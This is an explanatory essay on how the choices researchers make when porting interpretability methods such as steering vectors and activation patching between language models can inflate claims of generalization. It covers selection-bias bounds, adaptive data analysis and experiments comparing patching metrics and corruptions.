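# How much researcher adaptation hides inside claims that a method generalizes

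## What has to be chosen when a method is moved to a new model

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a neural network, usually a language model, to explain or change what the model does. Researchers normally develop a method on one model and then port it, which means applying it to another model. An adaptation is any choice a researcher makes or remakes so that the method works on the new model. Papers that report a successful port often say that the method "generalizes", but the strength of that claim depends on how many adaptations the researchers made. The same problem arises for evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do.

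A researcher whose method works on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, may want to report that it also works on Llama, Meta's family of openly downloadable models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) were in roughly this position in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the word "Love" and recorded the activations at one layer, then did the same for "Hate". They subtracted the second set from the first to get a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They multiplied this vector by a number, called the strength, and added it to the activations at the same layer. The model had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after this change it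 continued with a declaration of love.

They developed the method on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and then tried five vectors on Llama-13B. Four of the five also appear among their GPT-2-XL examples, at the same layer and strength. The vectors for praise and love worked again, but the other three failed. With the anger vector, at layer 20 and strength 10, Llama told somebody that they were very lucky. Llama still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris with a vector meant to move it to Rome, and still wrote about a child suffering a blow to the head with one meant to keep injuries out of the story.

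Turner and colleagues report these failures openly, but the failures have two possible explanations. Llama may have nothing inside it that corresponds to these vectors, or layer 20 and strength 10 may be the wrong values for Llama. Turner and colleagues kept the original settings, meaning the values that worked on the first model. Retuned settings, which come from a new search on the new model, might have made all three vectors work. The paper could then have reported five successes out of five, and the word "generalizes" would have applied to either result.

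A researcher who moves a method to a new model must choose the layer and strength again. The same goes for the component within the layer, the token position, the prompts, the metric and its threshold, the baseline, and the models on which to report results.

### Where in the network to act

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token position separately. Both read from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every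 possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

A method that reads or changes activations has to do so at some definite place, its hook point, and the place does not carry over by itself. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and Llama-13B has 40, so layer 20 lies about two fifths of the way through the first and exactly halfway through the second. Should the researcher keep the number or the proportion? Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates these two senses of "the same position" and points out that for attention heads the position within a layer means nothing at all. The order of heads in a standard transformer is arbitrary. The first head of layer 3 in one model has no particular reason to do the work of the first head of layer 3 in another, even if both models have the same architecture and the same training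 data. Anyone whose method relied on a particular head has to go and look for its counterpart. (Differences in how software packages lay out the two architectures make matters worse.)

The best layer also depends on what one is looking for. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues had most success with the love vector at layer 6 and with a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports tests on models deliberately trained to have known quirks. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones for the Italian food quirk, but the trend reversed for the military submarine quirk. A fixed rule such as "use the middle layer" would therefore have suited the food quirk but not the submarine quirk.

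Token position and steering strength also have to be chosen. Turner and colleagues always added their vectors from the first token of the prompt onwards. They found that later positions gave stronger steering, but that changing the last position reliably broke the model's syntax. The effect of a strength of 10 depends on how large the vector is relative to the activations it is added to. In GPT-2-XL that ratio falls from the early layers to the late ones, and it may differ in another model.

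### Prompts, metrics and thresholds

Activation patching, the second technique that matters throughout, locates the components that a model needs for a task. It copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and looks at how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
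2. In the corrupted run it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with the stored one from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer. Repeating the third run for every attention head shows which ones matter.

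Usually the answer shifts only part of the way, so the researcher needs a metric. One candidate is the probability of "Paris". Another is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it as follows:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8, or one half. The researcher then has to choose a threshold to decide which heads count. Zhang and Nanda list a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Another researcher could defend a different threshold and would get a different list.

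Much of this work uses a single test task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, or IOI, in which the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", who receives the drink, and the chosen wrong answer is "John". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56. In a prompt with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

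They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it, which means that they remove each component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the grammar stayed in place while the clue about the repeated name disappeared. How much of the full model's behaviour remains after this is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it with the logit difference m:

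faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of full model − m of empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the empty circuit scores 0.5, the full model scores 3.5 and the circuit scores 2.9, then faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8.

Published figures for how well GPT-2 small performs IOI differ. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Mueller and colleagues give its accuracy as 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives it as 79.7%. The test sentences differed, and so did the scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while Mueller and colleagues required the right name to be more probable than every other token. None of these figures is a mistake, but using one scoring rule on the old model and another on the new one could show a gain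 or loss that has nothing to do with the method being moved.

The prompts also need checking, because the logit difference compares two single tokens, and a name that is one token in one model may be several in another. Mueller and colleagues therefore checked that every name in their IOI set was one token in all the models they tested. A researcher who ports an older prompt set to Llama may have to replace some of the names, which changes the test.

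### Baselines and the choice of models

A baseline is the simpler method or untreated model against which a researcher measures a gain, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the size of that gain. In Turner and colleagues' tests on toxic language, OPT, an earlier Meta model, had an average toxicity score of 0.112 with steering. It scored 0.134 without steering, 0.200 with a prompt in place of the steering vector, and 0.122 with the best competing method. Steering therefore reduced the score by about 16%, 44% or 8%, depending on the baseline. On the newer Llama 3, steering lowered the score from 0.114 to 0.108, or about 5%. The unsteered Llama was already less toxic than the unsteered OPT, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean that steering had become worse.

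The last choice is which models to report. As Mueller and colleagues note, if a model cannot do a task, there is nothing for the method to explain. GPT-2 small got 6% of their four-option multiple-choice questions right and none of their addition problems, so leaving it out of those comparisons is reasonable. The choice is harder on IOI, where Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 99% and the much larger Llama-3.1 8B reached 71%. A researcher could keep Llama, drop it as too weak at the task, or keep only the prompts it answers correctly. Trott argues that there are no clear principles yet for what makes a sample of language models representative, so it is hard to show that any of these decisions is wrong.

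### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists had already named this problem "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices left open in a study, each of which can change its result. The phrase comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reviewed some 30 articles that measured reaction times. Most of the articles excluded responses for being too fast, but "too fast" could mean the fastest 2.5%, or anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result. To show that such choices can produce a false finding, the three researchers used them in a real experiment with 20 students and obtained a statistically significant result that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people almost a year and a half younger.

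Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a positive result, rather than bad faith. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, regretted the spread of the phrase, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis tend to think the problem does not apply to them. In their notation, T is a statistical test, y the data and φ the analysis choices. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ). One who goes fishing tries many versions and reports the best. Gelman and Loken describe an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They think this case is common.

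Moving a method to a new model can involve hidden choices even when the researcher runs only one experiment and doesn't search for a good result. Suppose she tries a steering vector at the middle layer of a Llama model, sees a good result and stops. If the middle layer had failed, she would have tried another layer, and perhaps another prompt after that. Her paper will describe the method as steering at the middle layer, but her procedure was to start there and keep trying alternatives until something worked.

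Circuit research leaves many such choices to the researcher. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists seven in finding an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the kind of ablation, the metric and the size threshold. Each option it considers for these choices comes from a published implementation.

### Selection bias and real fitting

One way that choices made for a new model can raise a reported result is selection bias, the upward error that comes from reporting the best of many noisy results. Suppose a steering vector has no effect on a new model, which writes a favourable film review half the time with or without it. A researcher tries the vector at 20 layers and scores 50 reviews at each. By chance, some layers will score above 50% and others below. If the layers' scores are independent, the best of the 20 will reach 60% or more in nearly nine out of ten such searches. If the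 researcher then generated 50 new reviews at the best layer, around 50% of them would be favourable.

Fitting the settings to a new model can also produce a real improvement. Suppose the vector worked at layer 6 of the old model. On the new model it does nothing at layer 6 but makes 80% of reviews favourable at layer 14. The 80% is accurate and will hold up on fresh reviews, but a claim based on it should mention the search. A reader who tries the published settings on a third model may well see the method fail, and to repair it would need the time, scored examples and access to the model's internals that the first researcher had. Such searches are ordinary practice. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), for instance, used a grid search over all layers and a range of strengths to choose the settings for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a separate search for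 GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion.

Most retuned results probably contain both selection bias and real fitting. Suppose the original settings score 50% on the new model and the best setting in the search scores 84%. On held-out data, which the researcher used neither to build the method nor to choose its settings, that same setting scores 80%. Then about 4 points of the apparent gain are selection bias and about 30 are real fitting. A paper that reports only the 84% hides both. Reporting only the 80% instead deals with the selection bias, but readers still can't tell that the method did nothing until someone retuned it.

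Held-out data are fairly common in interpretability benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues provide one set of examples for finding circuits, another for tuning, and a private test set whose IOI sentences contain names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. This guards well against settings that scored well by chance. But researchers can still tune a method separately for each of the four models, so a good score on all four may depend on four separate fittings.

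The record of the search for settings also matters, and it is often sparse. Turner and colleagues report more than most. For each demonstration on GPT-2-XL, they generated three pairs of completions, with and without steering, and printed the pair they found most compelling. They also left out one of twelve vectors because its completions were unimpressive. Their search usually covered layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20, but they say they lack complete statistics for it, so readers can't tell how many settings failed before each success.

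Researchers can also select which models to report. If a researcher ports a method to eight models and reports the three on which it did best, testing those three on new prompts will not correct a claim about language models in general. That requires testing the method on models outside the original eight.

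## How much choice alone can raise a reported result

Simulations and proofs show how large selection bias can become. Its size depends mainly on how many options the researcher could choose from and how many test items each score is based on.

Simmons and colleagues simulated the problem for psychology experiments. A computer drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants, with no real difference between the groups, and ran a standard significance test. A researcher who plans one such test and uses the usual threshold, p < .05, finds a false difference 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues then allowed four common freedoms and counted how often at least one of the resulting tests came out significant:

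- Measuring two related outcomes, then testing each of them and their average, gave a false positive in 9.5% of samples.
- Adding 10 participants per group whenever the first test failed gave 7.7%.
- Controlling for gender, or for an interaction between gender and treatment, gave 11.7%.
- Running three conditions and reporting either two of them or all three gave 12.6%.

A researcher who used all four found a false effect in 60.7% of the 15,000 simulated samples. A stricter threshold of p < .01 reduced this to 21.5%, still more than twenty times the nominal 1% rate.

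Each of these freedoms has a rough counterpart in a port. A researcher can score the model by probability or by logit difference, generate more prompts when the first batch is inconclusive, restrict the analysis to prompts the model answers correctly, or leave out one of the models. The 60.7% does not apply to ports, because the number of options and the similarity between them will differ. It also measures how often a researcher will find an effect that isn't there, not how many points the choices add to a score.

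### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a researcher tries k settings and reports the highest score. Each measured score equals the setting's true score plus a random error, and σ is the standard error, the typical size of that random error. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves that the largest of the k errors is, on average, at most

σ√(2 ln k)

as long as large errors are about as rare as they are under a normal curve, or rarer. The winning setting's own error cannot exceed the largest error in the whole set. The formula therefore also limits how far the winning score lies above the truth, on average.

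The proof takes only a few steps. Choose any positive number s and replace each error X with e^(sX), which makes the large errors dominate. The largest of these k exponentials cannot exceed their sum, and each has an average of at most e^(s²σ²/2), so the largest has an average of at most k·e^(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

average of the largest error ≤ (ln k)/s + sσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln k)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2 ln k).

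A steering method can require choosing the layer, the number of attention heads that contribute to the vector, and the strength. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) searched a grid of every layer, 8 head counts and 8 strengths, with 50 test items per task. On a model with 32 layers, such a grid has 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 settings. Identifying one of them takes 11 bits, or 11 yes-or-no answers, because 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11.

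Now suppose that the true accuracy is 50% at every setting. With 50 items, one score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The factor √(2 ln 2,048) is about 3.9, so the best score could be inflated by up to about 28 points on average, and a method at chance level could appear to reach 78%. With 500 items the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the limit to about 9. The same formula gives the limits for smaller searches:

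| What the researcher varies | Settings | Bits | Limit with 50 items | Limit with 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8 | 3 | 14 points | 5 points |
| Layer | 32 | 5 | 19 points | 6 points |
| Layer and strength | 256 | 8 | 24 points | 7 points |
| Layer, strength and head count | 2,048 | 11 | 28 points | 9 points |

Trying 8 settings is enough to produce half of the possible inflation, so a researcher who tried "only a few strengths" on 50 items has less protection than she might think. Going from 256 settings to 2,048 adds only about 4 points.

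These figures are upper limits, but the actual inflation can come close to them. If the 2,048 scores were independent, the best would average about 74%, an inflation of 24 points, compared with the limit of 28. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the bound as nearly sharp for independent normal errors. The bound doesn't require independence, so it still applies to a real grid, where the settings are never independent.

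Correlation between settings makes the real inflation smaller. Moving a steering vector from layer 14 to layer 15 may change only a few answers, and all settings share the same 50 test items. If those items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Choosing the best setting adds inflation only through errors that differ between settings. If the errors are normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, reducing the limit from 28 points to 14.

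*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity among 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from a random search over training settings, a case closer to a steering grid, were also more alike than they would be by chance.

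ImageNet's standard set for comparing models has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without allowing for similarity between models, researchers could test 257,397 models of average accuracy on it and, with 95% probability, measure every one to within one percentage point. Picking the best of a fixed list of models is therefore a minor concern with 50,000 test items, though it is a serious one with 50.

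Inflation is also smaller when one setting is much better than the rest. If layer 14 has a true accuracy of 90% and every other layer is at 50%, layer 14 will score highest almost regardless of the noise, and its reported score will be close to its true accuracy. Inflation is worst when the settings are about equally good, including when none of them works.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

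The researcher could have written down all 2,048 settings before seeing any scores. But a researcher working on a new model usually tries a layer, looks at the result, then rewrites the prompts and tries again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the general theory of this situation, which they call adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

In theory, when a researcher tests t models on the same N items, the largest error grows like √(log t / N) if she fixes all the models in advance. If she designs each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(t / N). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 for the fixed list, but by as much as 10 for the adaptive search.

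The difference comes from the models she would have tested if the scores had been different. If each score can lead her to one of two next models, then after t rounds she could have ended up at any of about 2^t models, though she reached only one. Replacing k with 2^t in the best-of-k bound turns ln k into t ln 2, which gives the faster growth. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of this research, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues connect these untaken branches with Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths.

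*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show how far a reported score can drift from the true accuracy. The researchers generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label and kept a variable only if the correlation had the same sign, and at least a minimum size, in both halves. Each label was then predicted by a vote among the 500 kept variables with the strongest training correlations.

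Checking every variable against held-out data can inflate a reported result if the same data are then used to measure accuracy. The analyst measured the vote's accuracy on the same held-out examples and obtained more than 63%. Each of the 500 variables had passed the check partly because it happened to fit those examples slightly, and the vote added up these small advantages. With 10,000 test items, one score has a standard error of only half a point, so a researcher picking the best model from a fixed list would need more than 10^146 models to gain 13 points.

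Something similar can happen in circuit research. A researcher may test attention heads one at a time on a set of prompts, keep each head that raises the score a little, and then report the combined circuit's score on the same prompts. She may have run only a few hundred tests, but the reported score depends on a few hundred choices she made using those prompts.

Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy called Thresholdout, a procedure through which the analyst accesses the held-out data. If a model's training and held-out scores are close, the procedure confirms only that. Otherwise it returns a noisy estimate of the true score. The analyst learns too little about individual held-out examples to fit them easily, which prevented the false gain in the noise experiment.

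The √(t / N) rate describes a worst case. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst case is milder when each question has many possible answers instead of two. Overfitting in practice seems milder still. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle prediction contests with final rankings on data that the organisers had used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle's contests in 2014 as clear evidence of overfitting, because entrants could adjust their models after each public score. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that ordinary researchers come near the worst case, though it is less reassuring for a port tuned on 50 prompts.

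### Rip van Winkle's Razor

The adaptive bound is hard to apply to a published result because nobody knows how many models the researchers tried or what they learned from each. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) avoid this problem by looking at the final model instead of the search. They ask how long a description someone would need to reproduce that model.

At most about 2^b models can be described in b bits. If the researcher's final model is one of them, the best-of-k argument applies to the whole collection, however long and adaptive the search was, and the gap between measured and true error is at most a small constant times √(b / N). (Arora and Zhang write the number of bits as k.) The noise experiment is consistent with this bound. Naming 500 variables out of 10,000 takes nearly 2,900 bits, and with 10,000 test items the bound allows a false gain of about 31 points,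 well above the 13 that occurred.

The bound is useless if we describe a modern network by listing its millions or billions of parameters, because the list would take far more bits than there are test items. Arora and Zhang point out that a scientific referee does not need the parameters, because she can train the network again from a new random start. She needs only the instructions for training it, and their length depends on what she already knows.

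"Rip van Winkle's Razor" addresses the description of a training method to an imaginary referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. She is informed, meaning she knows everything anyone knew when she fell asleep, and unbiased, meaning she knows nothing discovered since. An instruction such as "train with momentum 0.9" is short because momentum was a familiar technique before ImageNet existed. The instruction "use batch normalization" is not enough, because researchers invented that technique later, and it may have become popular precisely because it did well on ImageNet. The description has to spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

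Since the referee's knowledge cannot depend on the test items, only the description can carry information about them. Arora and Zhang's exact bound, which holds with 95% probability in their calculations, is

true error ≤ measured error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + 16.6) / N)

where p is the upper limit on the true error itself, found by solving the equation. The 16.6 covers the 5% risk of being wrong and the fact that the description's length is not known in advance.

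Arora and Zhang worked this out for ResNet-152, an image classifier. Its measured error on the 50,000 ImageNet images was 4.49%, where an error means that the right label was not among the model's five best guesses. They fitted the instructions into 426 bits, about as much as 53 characters of plain text, so the true error is at most 7.39%. Years of shared work on the same images could therefore have hidden at most 2.9 points of error.

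The count of 426 bits depends on some debatable choices by the researchers. They assume that the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier classifier whose design may predate the test set, and they count English at one bit per character. Without AlexNet, the description grows to 729 bits and the limit to 8.49%. At ten bits per word, the description takes 556 bits with AlexNet and 1,032 without it, and the limits are 7.89% and 9.49%. The bound is still useful under the least favourable count.

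### Counting the extra instructions for a port

Arora and Zhang do not discuss ports, so what follows is an illustration and not a published result. Imagine a reader who knows the original paper thoroughly but has seen no results on the new model. How much more would somebody have to tell her before she could reproduce the reported success? For a steering method, the list might be:

- Use layer 14 out of 32 (5 bits).
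- Use the fourth of eight strengths (3 bits).
- Build the vector from the sixth of eight head counts (3 bits).
- Add the vector at every token instead of only the last (1 bit).
- Use the second of eight prompt templates (3 bits).

The total is 15 bits. If the researcher reports accuracy on the same items she used to choose these settings, the best-of-k bound on average inflation is about 32 points with 50 items and 10 points with 500. As with ResNet-152, the bound doesn't depend on how many settings she tried or whether she kept a record.

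Writing free text involves many more bits of choice than picking from a menu. Suppose the method worked on the new model only after the researcher wrote a new 20-word prompt for it. At ten bits per word, the prompt contains 200 bits, and with 500 test items the limit on inflation rises to 37 points. With 50 items the limit exceeds 100 points, so it excludes nothing. The actual inflation would probably be far smaller, since most 20-word prompts are not serious candidates, but a reader has no easy way to work out how much smaller.

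The count is only as accurate as the menus it is based on. If the researcher considered just eight templates because she had already seen other kinds fail on the same test items, 3 bits is too few. A rule that she invented after looking at the scores, such as "steer two fifths of the way up", also belongs on the list, however natural it sounds afterwards. Keeping the original settings adds nothing to the list, and neither does following a rule that the original paper already states.

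These are all bounds on selection bias, and they shrink as the test set grows. With 50,000 items, 15 bits of choice can inflate the result by at most about one point, and testing on fresh held-out data removes the inflation. In either case, a reader would still need the same 15 bits of instructions to make the method work.

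## Experiments that change the metric, the corruption and the window in activation patching

Some choices change a result even when the test set is large enough to keep chance errors small. In activation patching, a researcher must choose how to corrupt the prompt, which metric to use and how many layers to patch at once. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic test of these choices. They repeated well-known experiments under different settings, mostly on GPT-2 models, and compared the components found under each setting.

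### The claim under test

Their main test case was a claim about where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which are its tokens' vectors before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

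Meng and colleagues then restored clean activations at one place after another. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers around layer 17, at the subject's last token, brought the probability back to 15.0%. Restoring attention layers at the same token added only 1.6 points. They concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers while it processes the subject's last token. They patched ten layers together because single MLP layers generally had negligible effects.

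They did check whether the pattern depended on the corruption, and it held with two other noise distributions and with extra noise on the token after the subject. Noise of only one standard deviation was too weak to show much. All of these checks used noise, and none replaced the subject with a different one.

### Noise or a replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and they used each in turn as the clean and the corrupted prompt. In each patched run, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token.

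GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement on any of the metrics tested. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. A researcher who had started with replacement might never have singled out the middle layers.

Replacement sometimes gives more concentrated results than noise. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J on simple arithmetic, the concentration was up to four times as strong with replacement for addition and subtraction, but nearly the same with both corruptions for multiplication. So there is no fixed conversion between results obtained with noise and with replacement.

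### Three metrics

The experiments used three measures of how much a patch restores the right answer, r:

- **Probability:** P(r) in the patched run − P(r) in the corrupted run.
- **Logit difference:** the rescaled effect defined earlier, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).
- **KL divergence:** D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, patched). Here D(p, q) is the sum, over every possible next token t, of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when two runs give identical predictions and grows as they move apart.

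An invented example shows how far the metrics can disagree. Suppose a model can answer only "Mary", the correct answer, or "John". Mary's logit is 3.5 above John's in the clean run and 3.5 below it in the corrupted run, so "Mary" has a probability of 2.9% in the corrupted run. Restoring a helpful head raises the logit difference by 2, and restoring a harmful head lowers it by 2.

| Metric | Helpful head | Harmful head |
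|---|---|---|
| Probability | +15.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Logit difference | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| KL divergence | +1.77 | −1.92 |

The two heads act equally strongly, but the harmful one looks unimportant when measured by probability. The probability of "Mary" can't fall below zero, so no head could lower it by more than 2.9 points. If a corruption pushes the right answer's probability close to zero, this metric won't detect harmful components.

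Logit difference has its own weakness, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer has a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only damages the model can narrow the gap and look like a partial recovery. If such a patch moved the difference in the example from −3.5 to −1, it would score 2.5/7, or 0.36, which is more than the helpful head scored, even though the patch restored no information about Mary. To catch this, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

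The choice of metric also affects the claim that facts are recalled at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every token and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability but 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect under the second metric.

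### Which attention heads each combination finds

For their second main experiment, Zhang and Nanda returned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the replacement method changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The noise method adds noise to the second "John" instead. They then restored one attention head at a time and applied their two-standard-deviation detection threshold.

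Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads of their circuit into classes. Name movers copy a name to the output, while negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Duplicate token heads and induction heads identify repeated names through different mechanisms. For each combination, the table shows how many heads it detected in each main class.

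| Corruption and metric | Name movers (3) | Duplicate token (2) | S-inhibition (4) | Negative name movers (2) | Induction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement, KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

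No combination detected more than 8 of these 13 heads, and only four heads appeared in all six lists.

The problem in the invented example also occurred in a real case, with a negative name mover called head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, both counted from zero). After replacement, the right name had an average probability of 3%, so no head could score below −0.03, and the cut-off for detection was about −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and so was not detected. After noise, the right name had a probability of 13%, which left enough room for the probability metric to detect the head. In a further test, replacing all the names in the prompt with three unrelated names reduced the probability to 0.05%. The probability metric then missed both negative name movers, while logit difference still detected them.

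The results in the table also depend on which word the researchers corrupted. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead of the second "John", five of the six combinations detected all three name movers, but none detected any S-inhibition heads. Corrupting different words removes different information, so each version traces a different part of the computation.

Head 0.10, in the first layer, gave the oddest result. With noise corruption, it appeared harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence, and it had a smaller negative effect on logit difference. With replacement, it never appeared harmful. Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps, because on clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition.

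Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states that never occurred in training, so the model's components stop working as usual. Head 0.10, which reads the noisy embedding directly, largely stopped attending back to the first "John" under noise. The name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name on clean prompts, but under noise they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference under replacement (1.04 on the rescaled measure) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

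They call this evidence tentative and do not say that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated. Replacing the prompt with another ordinary sentence does not fully remove the concern, because a patched run still mixes activations from two sentences. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that mixing can produce unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues stress that such states are often harmless, and that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

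Two smaller tests gave mixed results. In one, where GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, noise and replacement picked out mostly different heads. In the other, a four-layer model completed the documentation of a Python function. The lists of heads varied again, but all six combinations included the two heads that earlier research had identified as moving the answer into place.

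### One layer or several

Patching several neighbouring layers together can make a weak effect look strong. To measure this, Zhang and Nanda also patched each MLP layer alone and added up the effects. If layers 14 to 18 work independently and each recovers one point alone, patching all five together should recover about five points.

With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peak was 1.40 times the sum for a three-layer window, 1.75 times for five layers and 1.59 times for ten. Single-layer patching showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

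The layers in a window may together carry out a step that none can do alone. Patching them jointly may also keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. In either case the result applies to the whole window, so a peak plotted at layer 17 does not show that layer 17 stores the fact.

Researchers also change the width of the window. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a follow-up on the same factual-recall claim, uses a default window of five layers instead of ten. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, which has 28, so keeping a ten-layer window when moving from GPT-2 XL to GPT-J gives a much coarser map.

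The window width needed also depends on the corruption. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with a learned constant vector in place of the subject's embeddings. With a window of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt, peak recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. In a stretch of layers that seemed unimportant, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Three attention layers now stood out even when restored individually. The researchers trained each constant to maximize recovery from the restored component, which favours high peaks. They measured the results on held-out prompts, so selection bias does not explain the difference, but anyone who applies this method in a new setting has to train the constants again.

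### Whether the recommendations carry over

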